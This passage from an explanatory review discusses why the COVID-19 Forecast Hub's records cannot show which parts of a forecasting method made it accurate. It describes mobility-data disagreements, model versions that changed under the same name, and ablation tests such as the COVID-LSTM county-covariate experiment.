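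### What the Hub's records can't explain

The Hub's archive shows what each team predicted, but it can't show which part of a method made a forecast good or bad. Lopez and colleagues say that the teams' descriptions of their methods varied too much in detail to link methods to performance. Studies also disagree about how many models used mobility data. Abrar and colleagues write that more than half of the Hub's models did, but Lopez and colleagues counted seven of 26. The two studies cover different sets of models, which may account for some of the difference.

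Other researchers usually can't rerun the models to check. *MSGNN* compared its network with the forecasts that Hub teams had submitted, because most of the teams had not released their code. Comparing submitted forecasts shows whether a new model is more accurate, but not why.

Methods also changed while their names stayed the same. The University of Southern California's SIkJα model appeared in a paper in July 2020, before any vaccine was available. By 2023, *MSGNN* described it as a model with vaccines and multiple variants. A single average score for SIkJα therefore covers several versions. The same applies to LNQ-ens1, whose weights could change every week, and to the Hub's trained ensemble.

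The closest thing to a controlled comparison in the archive is a pair of models that differ in only one or two ways, such as the plain and trained ensembles. The Hub baseline and CEID-Walk are another pair. Both carry recent counts forward, but CEID-Walk also removes outliers. CEID-Walk is not among the models that beat the baseline for both the states and the nation, so removing outliers probably did not improve the naive forecast much. The two models may also have calculated their intervals differently.

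Lopez and colleagues recommend ablation analyses, in which researchers remove one feature of a model at a time and rerun it on the same data. They also want researchers to test the whole process, from preparing the data to producing the final forecast. How a team handles a backlog of old cases, for example, could affect its score more than whether it uses an SEIR model or a neural network.

### Controlled tests

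Lucas and colleagues ran a small controlled test on COVID-LSTM by building a second version that added eight fixed characteristics of each county: population density, median household income, the share of rural land, the share of votes for Donald Trump in 2016, and the shares of residents who were Black, Hispanic, Indigenous or over 65. They kept everything else the same.

Adding county characteristics such as poverty and age made no useful difference. One week ahead, the average error was 88.05 cases per county with them and 87.29 without them. Past case counts may already reflect most of what these characteristics could add, because if poverty or age speeds up transmission in a county, its counts will rise faster.

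Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the model's predictive power came from the time series and the Facebook data. The test shows that the fixed characteristics weren't needed, but every version included both past cases and Facebook data, so it can't show how much either contributed. It also covers only one-week forecasts, where irregular reporting accounts for much of the error. Income or age could still matter at four weeks.

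*Augmented data and neural networks for robust epidemic forecasting* (2025) uses data from Italy to test neural networks that predict infections from the most recent values in the series. It trains the networks on both real and simulated data, using between three and ten past values. The number of past values made no significant difference with either kind of data, but the typical error was about ten times larger with real data than with simulated data.
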